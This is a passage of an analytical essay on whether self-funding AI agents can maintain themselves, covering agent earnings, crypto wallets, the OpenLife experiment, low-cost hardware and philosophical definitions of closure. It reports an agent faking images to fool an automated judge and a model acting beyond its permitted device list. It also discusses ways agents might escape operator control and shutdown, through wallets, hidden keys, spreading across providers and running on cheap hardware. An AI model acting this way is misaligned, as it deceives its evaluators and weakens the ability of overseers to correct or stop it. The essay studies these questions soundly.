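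In the July tests, the evaluators let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project and the other models up to $50. If they always spent the maximum, an agent running Opus 4.8 would have roughly broken even and one running Fable 5 would have lost about $53 per attempt. An agent running Fable 5.2 would make money as long as an attempt cost less than $248. By this crude measure, the best agents may have become profitable during 2026.

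The calculation favors the agents in several ways. It assumes they succeed as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones. It leaves out the cost of finding clients and winning their trust, since the benchmark gives each agent a project with a written brief and all the necessary files. The evaluators also supplied a powerful graphics processor.

An agent also has to judge whether its work is good enough to deliver. The July system included a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. This helped, but AI judges are still poor substitutes for human ones. 新智元 reports that automated judging overstated GPT-5.5's acceptance rate almost threefold. In one case GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fakes only by opening the model itself. An agent that budgeted using such judgments would expect far more income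 than it got.

Other tests of paid work had less favourable results. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gave models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI regularly do, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. The 65% score is compatible with the Remote Labor Index, because a model can do two-thirds of what a task requires and still produce something that nobody would pay for.

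Qu and colleagues respond to doubts about agents' earning power by arguing that an agent needs to be good at only one profitable kind of work, and could run only when that work is available. This seems right, and the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year makes their argument stronger than it was in April. We don't yet know whether an agent can find that work for itself.

### What a wallet does and doesn't provide

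An agent that earns money needs somewhere to keep it. Banks generally want a customer with a legal identity, which agents lack. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't require one, because whoever holds its secret key controls the money. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, list the features of cryptocurrencies that matter for AI: people or programs can open accounts and send money without registering, payments are irreversible, and programs can set the rules for settling them. They see promise in payments by agents but think the field still has to show that cryptocurrency handles them better than ordinary payment systems.

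An agent can use a wallet to pay its bills automatically, but it still depends on whoever runs its machines. The program that uses the wallet's secret key runs on a host, and an ordinary host's operator could copy the key. The operator could also switch the machine off, leaving the money unused.

Some technical measures reduce this dependence. Allen and colleagues describe trusted execution environments, which are isolated parts of a processor that can hide a program and its data from outsiders. One might protect the key from the machine's operator, but the operator could still cut the power. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind cryptocurrencies, are much harder to switch off because many computers maintain them together. However, they carry out specific kinds of computation, such as processing transactions, and running a large language model on one would be impractical. The machine's operator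 could therefore still easily turn off an agent's model, even if the agent's money is very hard to seize.

US export controls interrupted the July test of Fable 5 on the Remote Labor Index after 218 of the 240 projects. The evaluators had money to spend but could no longer use the model. A self-funding agent that lost access this way could have switched to the next-best model, Opus 4.8, but its expected pay per project would have fallen by about half.

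Qu and colleagues argue that control by cloud companies and governments affects how common self-sovereign agents are but can't prevent them entirely, because an agent could spread its operations across providers and countries. That may be true of cloud hosting, which has many suppliers, but it is less convincing for the strongest models, which only a few companies offer.

Developers may also want to keep control of the money. Qu and colleagues consider three arrangements: an agent has its own wallet, shares one with the developer, or passes on part of its surplus as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. With a shared wallet, the developer can stop the agents by withdrawing the funds. The agents that people have most reason to build may therefore also depend most on their builders.

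### OpenLife: six agents on a budget

In the OpenLife experiment, Masumori and colleagues tested whether agents could support themselves outside a benchmark. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026, and gave them no task except to continue existing. The experiment was still running when they reported on it.

The agents used several companies' models:

| Agents | Model |
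|---|---|
| sami, uro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| liv, ne | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| me | GPT-5.4 |
| nyx | Gemma 4 26B, run locally |

A seventh agent, kei, changed code and settings for the project under human oversight and didn't have to support itself.

Each call to a model reduced an agent's budget. The researchers treated an empty budget as death, although it's debatable whether a program that someone can restart has died. The budget influenced how the agents behaved. A timer initially woke sami every five minutes, and on some nights dozens of these sessions used up most of the day's money, even though sami did little except go back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves, which gave them some control over their largest avoidable expense.

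#### What the agents earned

The agents began with a fixed balance of $600 and were supposed to earn enough to keep running after it was spent. None did. On 9 May the researchers introduced a "basic income" of $15 a day, which kept the agents running.

The agents tried to make money, but websites blocked their attempts and logins failed. They posted a lot but got little response, and at one point their posts were dismissed as "slop". They then wrote less, chose platforms that suited them better and put more effort into relationships. Uro also composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and sami wrote a blog, essays and a small game.

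Sami made the first sale after almost three months. It compiled 20 of its essays into a short book and put it on a payment platform, and six days later a stranger bought a copy for $5. Nobody had assigned this work, so the agent earned the money on its own initiative. But $5 pays for only eight hours at the daily rate. Even if the $600 and the $15 a day covered all six agents together, the subsidy had reached roughly $1,150 by then, and the sale repaid less than 0.5% of it.

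Masumori and colleagues partly blame the agents' machinery for sustained, self-directed work, which was inadequate but improved during the experiment. They also blame the internet, where agents have hardly any way to earn money because sign-up forms, phone checks and tests for human users keep them out. The researchers also observed that a model can be competent at solving a problem it is given but much weaker at finding problems whose solution would help it survive. The Remote Labor Index does not measure the ability to find such problems.

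Newer models might well earn more than OpenLife's did. In early 2026 the best result on the Remote Labor Index was about 4%, a tenth of what Fable 5.2 later achieved. But newer models would still face the same sign-up forms, and a thousand unsold pieces of music suggest that producing things was not the main difficulty.

#### How much people helped

The researchers created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes that the agents asked for. They also added programs and sensors while the experiment was running. They defend this as part of the method, arguing that agents can't yet get an identity or a wallet by themselves, so people temporarily stand in for an environment that doesn't exist. They didn't direct the agents' day-to-day behaviour, but they monitored it and could stop any agent.

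The break-even condition doesn't count unpaid human work like this. If, hypothetically, the researchers spent two hours a week on repairs and charged $50 an hour, the agents' weekly costs would nearly double, from $105 to $205. An agent that covers its bills only because volunteers repair it for free still has a sponsor in effect.

Having money and credentials also exposes an agent to fraud. Liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking who had sent it. No disaster followed, and the agents began to record how much they trusted each contact. They also warned each other about a fraudulent job marketplace. A laboratory benchmark would probably never reveal this kind of self-maintenance.

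#### Did the agents become more spontaneous?

At first the agents mostly responded to messages. Over time, a growing share of their posts on the chat service Discord were spontaneous, which the researchers defined as posts with no message from anyone else in the previous 15 minutes. This increase does not by itself show that the agents had developed a drive of their own.

In late April, the researchers removed OpenClaw's defaults against self-preservation from the prompt, along with a habit of staying silent when idle. They described the agent as "artificial life, living in the real world" and relabelled the speakers in its records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other". Spontaneous activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues say that these changes plausibly caused much of the rise, but that they can't separate their effect from spontaneous development. The agents could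 also find out that they were part of an artificial-life experiment, and several discussed it.

The 15-minute definition also makes the later plateau harder to interpret. The agents posted less overall after the daily allowance began, and in a quieter channel any given post is more likely to follow 15 minutes of silence. The spontaneous share could therefore stay high even if the agents' behaviour didn't change. This effect can't explain the earlier rise.

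The six agents' self-directed writing became easier to tell apart until mid-May, forming increasingly distinct clusters when the researchers converted it into numerical representations of its content. The agents remained hard to distinguish in conversation with each other. Their writing differed in subject, and the agents had different models and histories, so the result is evidence of specialization more than of self-production.

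Masumori and colleagues describe the agents' memory and learning mechanisms as partial steps towards closure. They say explicitly that they don't claim closure or autopoiesis, partly because the agents don't sustain themselves and the budget still comes from outside.

### Money from speculation

Some earlier projects got their income from cryptocurrency speculation. On Spore.fun, which launched in 2024, agents with their own wallets evolve, reproduce and compete in a shared environment. Qu and colleagues say that most such projects depend on a single source of income, typically issuing meme coins, whose value comes mainly from public attention. A change in one platform's rules could end that income.

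Such income can be large. A 2025 BBC headline called Truth Terminal, a chatbot that manages a social-media account and a wallet, a crypto millionaire. A million dollars would pay OpenLife's daily allowance for more than 180 years, so one windfall could satisfy the break-even condition over any practical period. OpenLife's $5, by contrast, came from selling something the agent had made.

Where an agent's money comes from may not matter much for self-maintenance. However much it has, an agent still needs someone willing to supply a machine and a model. Money does let an agent pay for upkeep it can't do itself, and Qu and colleagues mention a platform where agents can already hire people for physical tasks. Whether paying for a part counts as producing it is a separate question.

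### How little hardware is enough?

An agent that could run on cheap, common devices would depend less on any particular supplier. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) tested for Anthropic whether a model could run on such devices. They got one with 9 billion parameters running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried.

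*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) also describes a larger model, with 26 billion parameters, running on 15 networked Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each and together produced 0.39 tokens a second. The model was about the size of the one nyx used in OpenLife, so running a model of that size doesn't strictly require a data centre.

It is very slow, though. At 0.39 tokens a second, a 300-token paragraph takes about 13 minutes, and a full day yields some 34,000 tokens. An agent also has to read its instructions and notes each time it starts up. Saxton found that a small model on a single cheap computer read roughly three times as fast as it wrote. If the same ratio holds for these boxes, reading 5,000 tokens of notes would take more than an hour.

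Smaller models are faster but less reliable. Saxton's model had 1 billion parameters and generated about 13 tokens a second on a board with 4 gigabytes of memory. It passed six of eight simple checks. In one of the two it failed, it tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list of permitted devices. A version with 4 billion parameters needed more memory than the board had available.

The TV boxes are also poor value. Fifteen of them cost $825, more than OpenLife's starting balance. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, $825 would buy about 20 million tokens from a far stronger model, and the boxes would need more than a year and a half to generate that many. An agent trying to break even would do better to rent, although renting leaves it dependent on a provider. Owning the boxes would remove that dependence, but someone would still have to manufacture them, plug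 them in and replace them when they failed.

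## Do an agent's self-maintenance loops form a closed network?

An agent can repair its scaffold, rewrite its notes and, if it earns enough, rent the machine it runs on. Each activity helps sustain the others, so together they appear to form a closed network. We need a way to map and test these dependencies to find out whether the network is closed.

### Drawing the dependencies

Brown and Vittadello (2025), in *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs*, draw a system as a set of processes joined by arrows. An arrow from p to q means that p directly enables q, which requires two things:

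1. If p had not happened, q would not be happening.
2. There is some stretch of time during which p and q physically interact.

The spread of ribosomes through a cell, for example, directly enables the assembly of proteins. A tree dropping a seed enables a new plant to grow once it rains, but only indirectly, because there is a period in between when neither process is happening.

A graph is closed if every process in it has at least one arrow coming in from another process in the graph and at least one going out. Any closed graph must contain a cycle, because you can always step back from a process to one that enables it, and with a finite number of processes you eventually return to one you have already visited. Brown and Vittadello also prove that a graph is strictly closed, meaning that no smaller part of it is closed, exactly when it consists of a single cycle. So you can look for closure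 by looking for cycles.

This makes closure easier to find than under Montévil and Mossio's definition. Brown and Vittadello treat constraints as slow processes, so the members of a cycle don't have to constrain anything. Candles, tornadoes and the water cycle all contain closed cycles in this sense. Mossio and Bich hold that a system needs circularity to have purposes of its own, but that its structures must also constrain the flow of matter and energy that maintains them. After finding a cycle in the graph, one therefore still has to check whether it meets this second condition.

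Cycles can also appear or vanish depending on how one divides up the system. Brown and Vittadello give an example with three chemical reactions, in which the first enables the second and the second enables the third. This chain has no cycle. But if we group the first and third reactions into one process, that process and the second reaction enable each other, which forms a cycle. They conclude that closure depends partly on the observer's perspective. They also provide a way to check whether each cycle in a coarse graph corresponds to a cycle in the finer one. In the example it doesn't, so the cycle came from grouping two reactions together.

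They also point out that if the product of the second reaction breaks down quickly, that reaction has to keep running for the third to continue. If the product is stable and there is a large stock of it, the third reaction can continue for a long time without the second, and the arrow between them disappears. This matters a good deal for software, because files and money are both stable products.

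### Testing them by removing parts

A graph is only a set of claims about what depends on what. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, propose a six-step procedure for testing such claims:

1. State what the system is supposed to keep up, over what period, and where its boundary lies.
2. Identify the constraints, and estimate how fast each one acts, decays and gets renewed.
3. Draw the graph, including everything that comes from outside.
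4. Disturb one constraint at a time and check that the effects match the graph.
5. Remove a constraint and see whether the system restores it, replaces it or finds a way around it.
6. Repeat all this with other boundaries, divisions and time scales.

Step 4 is hard because many disturbances affect several parts at once. For instance, cutting the power stops every part of an agent, so it doesn't show how any two parts depend on each other.

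Step 5 matters most here. A claim of closure becomes weaker if the system can do without the part, can't restore it, or gets it from the host or the experimenter. The outcome is a "closure evidence profile", which gives each constraint a score from 0 to 1 for how well the evidence supports its place in a closed system. López-Díaz and Gershenson advise against adding the scores up into a single verdict.

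They say a trained language model on its own isn't autonomous in their sense, because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply or training, among other things. An agent with a scaffold, notes and an income does more than a model on its own, so it needs a separate analysis.

### An invented agent

This hypothetical example uses invented numbers. An agent runs a model with publicly available weights on one rented server. It finds small programming jobs online, and clients pay it in cryptocurrency. The rent is $70 a week, and its wallet holds $350. The agent can edit any part of its scaffold and its notes, and no person helps it from day to day. Assuming no daily help is generous, since the OpenLife agents needed a good deal of help.

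The wallet and the server each have to be treated as two things. The wallet holds money, which isn't a constraint because paying the rent uses it up, and a secret key, which is a constraint because the same key authorizes every payment. The server consists of hardware and a lease, which is the provider's agreement to run the agent's programs on that hardware for another week.

| Part | What it constrains | What makes it fail | Who or what restores it | How fast |
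|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | How the model responds to text | Damage to the file; competition from better models | The agent can download the file again, but only a developer can train a new model | Hours for a copy, months for a new model |
| Scaffold | What text the model gets and which commands run | Bad edits; changes in outside services | The agent, if its editing code still works | Minutes to hours |
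| Notes | Which jobs and edits the model chooses | Facts going out of date; bad rewriting | The agent | Minutes |
| Wallet key | Which payments go through | Loss or theft | Nobody, though the agent can create a new key for future income | Seconds for a new key |
| Lease | Which machine runs the agent's programs | Unpaid rent; the provider's decision to end it | The agent pays and the provider renews | Weekly |
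| Server hardware | How the computation proceeds | Worn or faulty components | The provider's technicians | Hours to days |
| Power lines and transformers | Where the electricity goes | Faults and storms | Staff of the data centre and the grid | Seconds to days |

Electricity isn't in the table because, like a cell's food, it gets used up. In Brown and Vittadello's graph of the simplest possible cell, food drifts in, and the metabolism and the membrane sustain each other. No arrow leads to the food, and the closed part of the graph contains only the metabolism and the membrane. In a more elaborate cell, the metabolism also makes pumps that bring in food. An agent that pays for its electricity is a little like this second cell, except that the agent doesn't make the equipment that delivers the electricity.

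### Scaffold and notes

The first loop is between the scaffold and the notes. Suppose a website changes how it lists jobs, and the agent's job-search code stops working. The model reads the error message, finds a note about how it fixed a similar fault last month, and rewrites the code. The scaffold then saves a new note about the repair. So the notes help shape the code, which in turn produces new notes.

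Notes and code both act as constraints, and each seems to directly help produce the other. So on a quick reading, they meet Montévil and Mossio's three conditions for closure.

A more detailed description casts doubt on this. The note-writing routine saved the note, and the note helped to repair the job-search code. The dependence ends there, because the job-search code plays no part in making the note-writing routine. It looks like a loop only because the word "scaffold" covers both pieces of code. The same thing happened when we lumped the first and third reactions together.

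The finer description would contain a loop if notes also helped the agent repair its note-writing routine. This could well happen, since agents do sometimes repair the machinery they use for repairs. Hope, for example, rewrote the code that assembles its reviews of its own changes. But someone has to find such a case, because an agent can edit "its code" and "its memory" without forming this loop.

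Even if the loop exists, it may affect only how well the parts work, not whether they exist. If someone deleted all the notes, the agent would still run and could still edit its code, though it might repeat some old mistakes. If someone deleted the scaffold, the notes would stay on the disk with nothing to read them. Neither case passes Brown and Vittadello's first check, which is whether one process would stop without the other. Montévil and Mossio's wording leaves more room, because the notes need only help produce something that the scaffold needs in order to act as a constraint. A note with the only record of a payment service's new address might qualify, but a note that clients prefer short messages wouldn't.

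OpenLife's identity files are a similar case. The agent sami once rewrote its SOUL file around a message to "the next self who wakes up", which told that self where to start reading. Masumori and colleagues describe such rewriting as "a limited but operational self-reconstructive loop". The file clearly influences the next session, but the timer starts that session and would presumably do so whatever the file contained.

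#### Does anything wear out?

An enzyme eventually falls apart even if nothing around it changes, but a program can stay the same, bit for bit, for many years. Programs usually fail because the world around them changes. Qu and colleagues point out that platforms change their policies, interfaces evolve, defences respond to what agents do, and opportunities for profit decay.

One could reasonably say that code has decayed when it can no longer log in to a website. Something is a constraint only in relation to a process, and this code no longer constrains the process of finding jobs there. When the agent repairs the code, it restores that constraint. But the comparison with an enzyme is limited, because a cell would have to keep replacing its enzymes even in a perfectly constant environment, while the agent's scaffold would need hardly any maintenance.

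The main exception is damage that agents do to themselves. An agent that fixes its own bad edits restores code that would otherwise stay broken, but it wouldn't have needed the repair if it had left the code alone.

### Wallet, server and scaffold

The second loop involves money. The scaffold and the model complete jobs, clients pay, a payment routine in the scaffold pays the server provider's rent, the provider renews the lease, and the server keeps running the scaffold.

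This loop affects whether the agent continues to exist. If the rent stops, the provider will switch off the server and eventually wipe its disk. The scaffold, the notes and the local copy of the weights will then be lost unless the agent has copies elsewhere. The loop is still present when the system is described in more detail, because the same server runs both the code that does the jobs and the code that pays the rent. In Brown and Vittadello's terms, the loop is a cycle of four processes in which working enables earning, earning enables paying, paying enables hosting, and hosting enables more work.

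The wallet is only weak evidence that the loops also form a closure of constraints. The agent's work replenishes the money, which isn't a constraint. The key needs no replenishing, because the agent created it once and it will work for as long as the agent keeps it safe.

The lease is a better candidate. It stays the same while the agent works, but it expires every week, so the loop does restore something that would otherwise run out. The payment routine and the lease also depend on each other, because the routine helps to renew the lease, which provides the machine on which the agent repairs the routine.

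However, Montévil and Mossio require the dependence to be direct, and the last step in renewing a lease happens in the provider's billing system, which records the payment and extends the agreement. The lease therefore depends only indirectly on the agent, and the pair isn't closed unless we count payment and renewal as a single step. Montévil and Mossio give no theoretical reason for requiring directness, so their requirement is a weak basis for deciding whether the pair is closed.

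#### How the balance affects the loop

A stock of money can break the loop in the same way as a stock of chemicals. With $350 in its wallet, the agent could stop earning today and keep running for five weeks. An agent with balance B and weekly cost c can run for B/c weeks without income. Over any shorter period, earning doesn't enable hosting, because the hosting would continue without it.

A gift of $36,400 would pay the agent's rent for ten years. The agent would be safer, but its work would no longer contribute to its survival over any period shorter than that. So a rich agent is less closed than a poor one. A cell, by contrast, still has to make its own enzymes however much food it has stored.

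Over a longer period, the agent's earnings count as part of the loop again, but the agent also faces failures it can't repair. Within several years, disks and processors will fail or become obsolete, and the model may be too weak to win any jobs. For the agent with $350, the loop looks closest to closed over a few months to perhaps a couple of years, when the rent matters but one can still treat the hardware and weights as permanent.

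### What would removing parts show?

To apply López-Díaz and Gershenson's procedure, we first have to state what the agent is supposed to maintain. Let's say it has to stay online and cover its costs for three months, and its boundary includes everything it stores or rents. We can then ask what would probably happen if someone removed each part.

If the job-search code disappeared, the agent could write it again, but it could restore lost editing code only if it had another way to change files, such as a command line. Without one, it also could not repair any later fault in the scaffold.

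The notes are harder to test. If they were deleted, the agent would soon write new ones, but it might not be able to rediscover everything in the old ones. Deleting them also shortens the model's input, which could change its behaviour regardless of what the notes said. A fairer test would replace them with irrelevant text of the same length.

Removing the weights would stop the model at once, but an ordinary program in the scaffold could detect this and download them again. Taken literally, Montévil and Mossio's definition would then include the weights in the closed set, because the scaffold steers the download that produces the local copy, and the model uses the weights to repair the scaffold. This seems wrong, since somebody else trained the model and the agent only downloaded the result. López-Díaz and Gershenson's rule handles the case better because it counts a part that the host supplies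 against closure.

Nothing inside the agent could replace the server hardware or the power lines.

The agent's components fit the description of a closed network to very different degrees. The scaffold fits well because the agent needs it, can usually restore it, and doesn't get it from anyone else. The notes fit less well because the agent can mostly do without them. The lease is in the middle, since the agent pays for it but the provider has to agree. The weights, hardware and power lines are all essential but come from outside.

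López-Díaz and Gershenson also suggest a number for a narrower property, which they call the Semantic Closure Index. It measures how far a system maintains its own interpreters, meaning the structures that turn symbols into effects, as a cell's machinery turns genes into proteins:

SCI = Σ W(i) × N(i) × F(i) / Σ W(i)

Here W(i) is how much interpreter i matters to the system's survival. N(i) is 1 if the system itself maintains the interpreter and 0 if not, and F(i) is 1 if disturbing the interpreter disrupts the system's sensing and control, and 0 if not. (They use different letters for N and F.)

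The invented agent has at least three interpreters. The weights turn notes into decisions, the scaffold turns the model's output into commands, and the processor turns code into operations. Removing any of them stops the agent, so we can give each a W of 1. The agent maintains only the scaffold, so its index is 1/3. But if we divide the scaffold into nine modules, all of them essential, the agent maintains nine of eleven interpreters and its index rises to 9/11, or about 0.82, although nothing about the agent has changed. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask researchers to report how sensitive such measures are to the way they divide up the system, and this index is very sensitive to it.

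OpenLife comes close to really testing one part, the income. The agents couldn't replace their starting money when it ran out, and an allowance kept them running. Under López-Díaz and Gershenson's rule, that allowance and the researchers' other help count against closure. Outside help is also part of OpenLife's design, since one of its background processes builds skills an agent lacks and prompts a human about anything it can't build.

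### The verdict depends on the definition

The agent doesn't meet Rosen's definition, which requires that whatever makes part of the system also be inside it. The model helps make the scaffold, so its weights have to be inside. But a developer's training program made the weights, and neither that program nor the people who wrote it are part of the agent. The processors were also made by things outside the agent. Even perfect edits to the scaffold would not bring the agent closer to meeting the definition.

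Under Montévil and Mossio's definition, closure depends on which parts are included in the set. The full set of parts in the table isn't closed, because nothing in the agent has a direct role in making the hardware or the power lines. A pair of parts from the table may still be closed.

Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *Closure of Self-Determining System Based on Causal and Constitutive Relations*, use "closure" in a sense that doesn't involve self-maintenance. They want to know whether the causes of a system's actions originate inside it. They consider a mechanism F that consists of at least two independent parts, c₀ and c₁. An input a leads F to produce an output b, which then changes c₀ and c₁, and so changes F itself.

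The invented agent fits this fairly well. F is the agent's way of responding, a is a message from a client, b is the set of edits the agent decides on, c₀ is its code and c₁ is its notes. But Ohmura and colleagues also require every part of the mechanism to belong to such a loop. The agent's responses also depend on its weights, which its output never changes. So the agent is closed only if we treat the weights as a fixed background rather than as part of the mechanism.

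*Layered Mutability* (2026) uses "autopoietic closure" even more loosely. An agent reaches it when its outputs become part of the data that reshape its own future "substrate". If the substrate means the weights, the invented agent doesn't qualify, but SEAL does because it learns from training material it wrote itself. SEAL meets this definition even though researchers supply its training program and machines. The risk described in the paper is that a self-training agent could become more consistent with itself but less responsive to outside correction. That concern is reasonable, but it has little to do with whether a system makes its own parts.

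| Definition | Is the invented agent closed? |
|---|---|
| Rosen | No, because outsiders make the weights and the hardware |
| Montévil and Mossio, all parts in the table | No, because nothing in the agent directly helps to make the hardware or the power lines |
| Montévil and Mossio, scaffold and notes | Yes, if notes help to repair the note-writing code and supply something it needs |
| Montévil and Mossio, scaffold and lease | Yes, if payment and renewal count as one step |
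| Brown and Vittadello, cycle of processes | Yes, over periods longer than B/c weeks |
| López-Díaz and Gershenson | No single verdict; strong evidence for the scaffold, weak or none for the weights and hardware |
| Ohmura and colleagues | Yes, if the weights count as background |
| *Layered Mutability* | No, unless the agent's outputs help to retrain its weights |

The definitions under which the agent can pass are those that allow us to leave the weights and the hardware out of the system.

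### Is closure too easy to achieve?

Many things might count as closed if we can choose which parts to include. In *Against Organizational Functions*, Garson (2017) raises a related problem, which philosophers call the liberality objection, for the theory that a part of a system can have a function because it helps the system, and so itself, persist. He argues that under this theory, things without functions would count as having them, and that three attempts to avoid the problem fail.

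In a well-known example of this kind from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, a hose in a laboratory springs a leak, and the escaping gas knocks out any scientist who tries to seal it. The leak persists because it knocks people out, but knocking people out isn't its function.

Defenders of closure reply that the leaking hose is only a cycle, like a thermostat's feedback loop, and this is a fairly good answer. On a frictionless billiard table, the balls could keep colliding forever, but no collision would produce a ball. Similarly, the gas protects the leak but doesn't make the hose or the hole.

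A harder case is a pair of short programs on the same computer. Each keeps a copy of the other in its working memory and checks once a minute that the other's file exists and that the program is running. If either check fails, it rewrites the file and restarts the program. Each program therefore produces the other, taking the last step itself without being used up by it, and neither is closed without the other. The pair meets all of Montévil and Mossio's conditions. It would also pass a removal test more convincingly than the invented agent, since the remaining program would restore the deleted one within a minute. Yet a student could write both programs in an afternoon, and hardly anyone would call them autonomous.

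Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest closed set counts doesn't exclude the two programs either, because they aren't part of a larger closed system on the computer. The computer does nearly all the work, but the definition sets no limit on outside help.

#### Closure as a way of building models

Another defence is that closure of constraints was meant as a framework for building models, not as a list of necessary and sufficient conditions. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can't maximise generality, realism and precision all at once. The theory of closure is very general, and researchers have to fill in the details for each case. On this view, the theory should be judged by whether the resulting models lead to good experiments, so a few strange counterexamples don't undermine it.

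There is some support for this in biology. Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto used the theory to model how mammary cells organize themselves in a three-dimensional culture. They described the constraints that act on the cells, including mechanical forces and the effects of other cells. Researchers can then add or remove constraints to see what each contributes.

The defence also works well for practical questions about agents. Listing the invented agent's constraints shows that it can run for only five weeks without income, that losing its editing code could make every later fault permanent, and that its provider can stop it at any time. This is useful to anyone who wants to keep such an agent running or shut it down. Even the two programs are no longer a problem for the defence, because if we model them as a closed pair, we correctly predict that both have to be deleted at once.

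But if closure is just a convenient way to model a system, then the fact that it fits an agent shows only that the model is convenient, and doesn't help us decide whether the agent is autonomous. A model can be useful even though the thing it describes lacks some of the properties in the model. Astronomers, for example, often treat planets as points.

Theorists of autonomy usually claim more than this. Mossio and Bich use closure to explain how organisms can have purposes of their own, and they conclude that closure outside biology "appears to be highly unlikely". These are claims about what organisms and other systems are like, so counterexamples matter. A theorist can't dismiss the two programs as a harmless side effect of modelling and then use the same definition to show that a cell is autonomous and an agent isn't.

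To exclude the two programs but keep the cell, the definition would need to specify how much of the making must happen inside the system. Montévil and Mossio require one internal maker for each part, while Rosen allows no outside makers. These requirements are very far apart, and an agent could take over much more of its own upkeep and still fall between them.

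## Organisms also depend on their surroundings, so why should an agent's dependence matter?

In August 2026, Rubin and colleagues argued that agents differ from organisms in this respect. They do accept that models adapt during a conversation, that agents act, observe the result and act again, and that stored memories carry over between sessions. They also accept that training on human feedback gives models stable dispositions that can look like goals, and that agents modify themselves in increasingly sophisticated ways.

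They object that these loops "do not regenerate the constraints that make those loops possible". An agent's cycle of acting and observing runs on a processor, for example, but repeating the cycle never produces one. They therefore call language models a case of "computationally mediated heteronomy", meaning that their organization and goals come from outside.

Taken literally, this is too sweeping, because some loops do regenerate some constraints. The scaffold is a constraint, and Hope has repaired code that it uses to review its own repairs. The narrower claim that the agents regenerate neither their weights nor their hardware seems true of every agent described so far.

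Rubin and colleagues list five things that language models get from outside: objectives, training procedures, evaluation criteria, computing infrastructure and energy. Energy shouldn't be on this list, because they say in the same paragraph that closed systems remain open to flows of matter and energy. Including it invites the reply that organisms also get energy from outside.

### Supplies and constraints

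Organisms also depend on things they don't make, such as sunlight for plants and oxygen for animals. Hernández and Vecchi (2019), in *The Interactive Construction of Biological Individuality Through Biotic Entrenchment*, go further and argue that probably no organism produces all of its own components. Mammals, for instance, can't synthesize every amino acid they need to make haemoglobin, so they get some by eating organisms that can. On this reasoning, a standard that disqualifies agents because they need electricity should also disqualify mammals because they need food.

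Montévil and Mossio distinguish the inputs that a process uses up, which we can call supplies, from the constraints that it leaves intact. Closure requires a system to make constraints, not supplies, so we need to know which of these an agent gets from outside.

| What the agent needs | Supply or constraint? | Rough counterpart in an organism |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Supply | Food |
| Messages and other incoming data | Usually a supply | Light and sound reaching the senses |
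| Grid control, which matches generation to demand | Constraint on the supply | Whatever regulates the food supply |
| Chips | Constraint | Ribosomes and enzymes |
| Operating system | Constraint | Mechanisms that coordinate a cell's activities |
| Weights | Constraint | Genome, or connections in a brain |

Data is harder to classify than electricity. Reading a web page doesn't use it up, so the page could count as a constraint under the definition. But it seems more natural to call the copy that the agent takes in a supply, because the agent turns it into a response and then discards it. A manual that the agent consults every day is more like a constraint.

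The same thing can also be consumed in one process and act as a constraint in another. Montévil and Mossio's example is ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell. A reaction that uses ATP's energy consumes it, but over the whole transfer of energy from where it is released to where it is used, the molecule ends up as it started and so counts as a constraint. A data centre's backup battery is similar, since each power cut drains its charge but leaves the battery in place.

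Grid control is a constraint that no agent maintains, but it shapes the electricity before the agent receives it. Organisms depend on constraints of this kind too. A plant doesn't maintain the Sun, and a cow doesn't make the enzymes that build grass. If organisms count as closed despite these dependencies, an agent's dependence on the grid shouldn't disqualify it.

The operating system is a constraint that an agent could partly take over. An agent with full control of a rented server can patch or replace its operating system, though the provider usually runs another layer of software underneath.

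That leaves the chips and the weights, which directly shape every step the agent takes. An agent can move from one server to another, but it always needs one to run on, so its mobility isn't a reason to leave the chips out. Similarly, *The Many-Body Problem of the Data Centre* (2026) describes autonomous machine labour as having many bodies, because its function isn't tied to any single one, but also stresses that AI is physical, however ethereal it may seem.

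So the reply works for electricity, most data and the grid, but not for the chips and the weights. This doesn't settle the matter, because organisms don't make all the constraints that act inside them. Hernández and Vecchi mention that some birds swallow stones to aid digestion. A stone in the gizzard grinds many meals and wears down only slowly, so it is a constraint that the bird didn't make.

### Parasites, symbionts and patients

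Some organisms depend on others far more than a bird depends on its stones. *Prochlorococcus*, an extremely common marine bacterium, has lost the gene for an enzyme that breaks down hydrogen peroxide. Hydrogen peroxide can kill it within hours in a culture without other microbes, but it survives in the sea because microbes around it remove the peroxide.

Hernández and Vecchi argue that *Prochlorococcus* is still closed on its own because, although it has lost one constraint, the others still maintain each other. Its neighbours don't need it in return, and it uses the water they clean in its own metabolism. Like grid control, the neighbours' enzymes act on a supply before it arrives.

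The same reasoning applies to many obligate parasites, which can't live without a host. A tapeworm has no gut, so it absorbs food that its host has already digested. It would starve without the host's digestive enzymes, but it builds its own cells from the food.

Bich (2019) gives a general reason for this leniency in *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems*. He says people confuse closure with self-sufficiency, whereas a closed system determines only "a subset of its own conditions of existence, not all of them". One of his examples is a crustacean that enters a fish's mouth, cuts off the blood supply to the fish's tongue until it falls off, and then attaches itself to the stump and serves as a tongue. The fish now relies on another animal for a constraint it used to make, but it is still a closed system.

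#### When closure belongs to the partnership

Endosymbionts, which live inside another organism's cells or body, are a harder case. The amoeba *Paulinella chromatophora* contains two photosynthetic bodies that descend from bacteria. These bodies can't reproduce alone, and they import proteins that the amoeba makes. Mitochondria, which release energy in our cells, also import most of their proteins.

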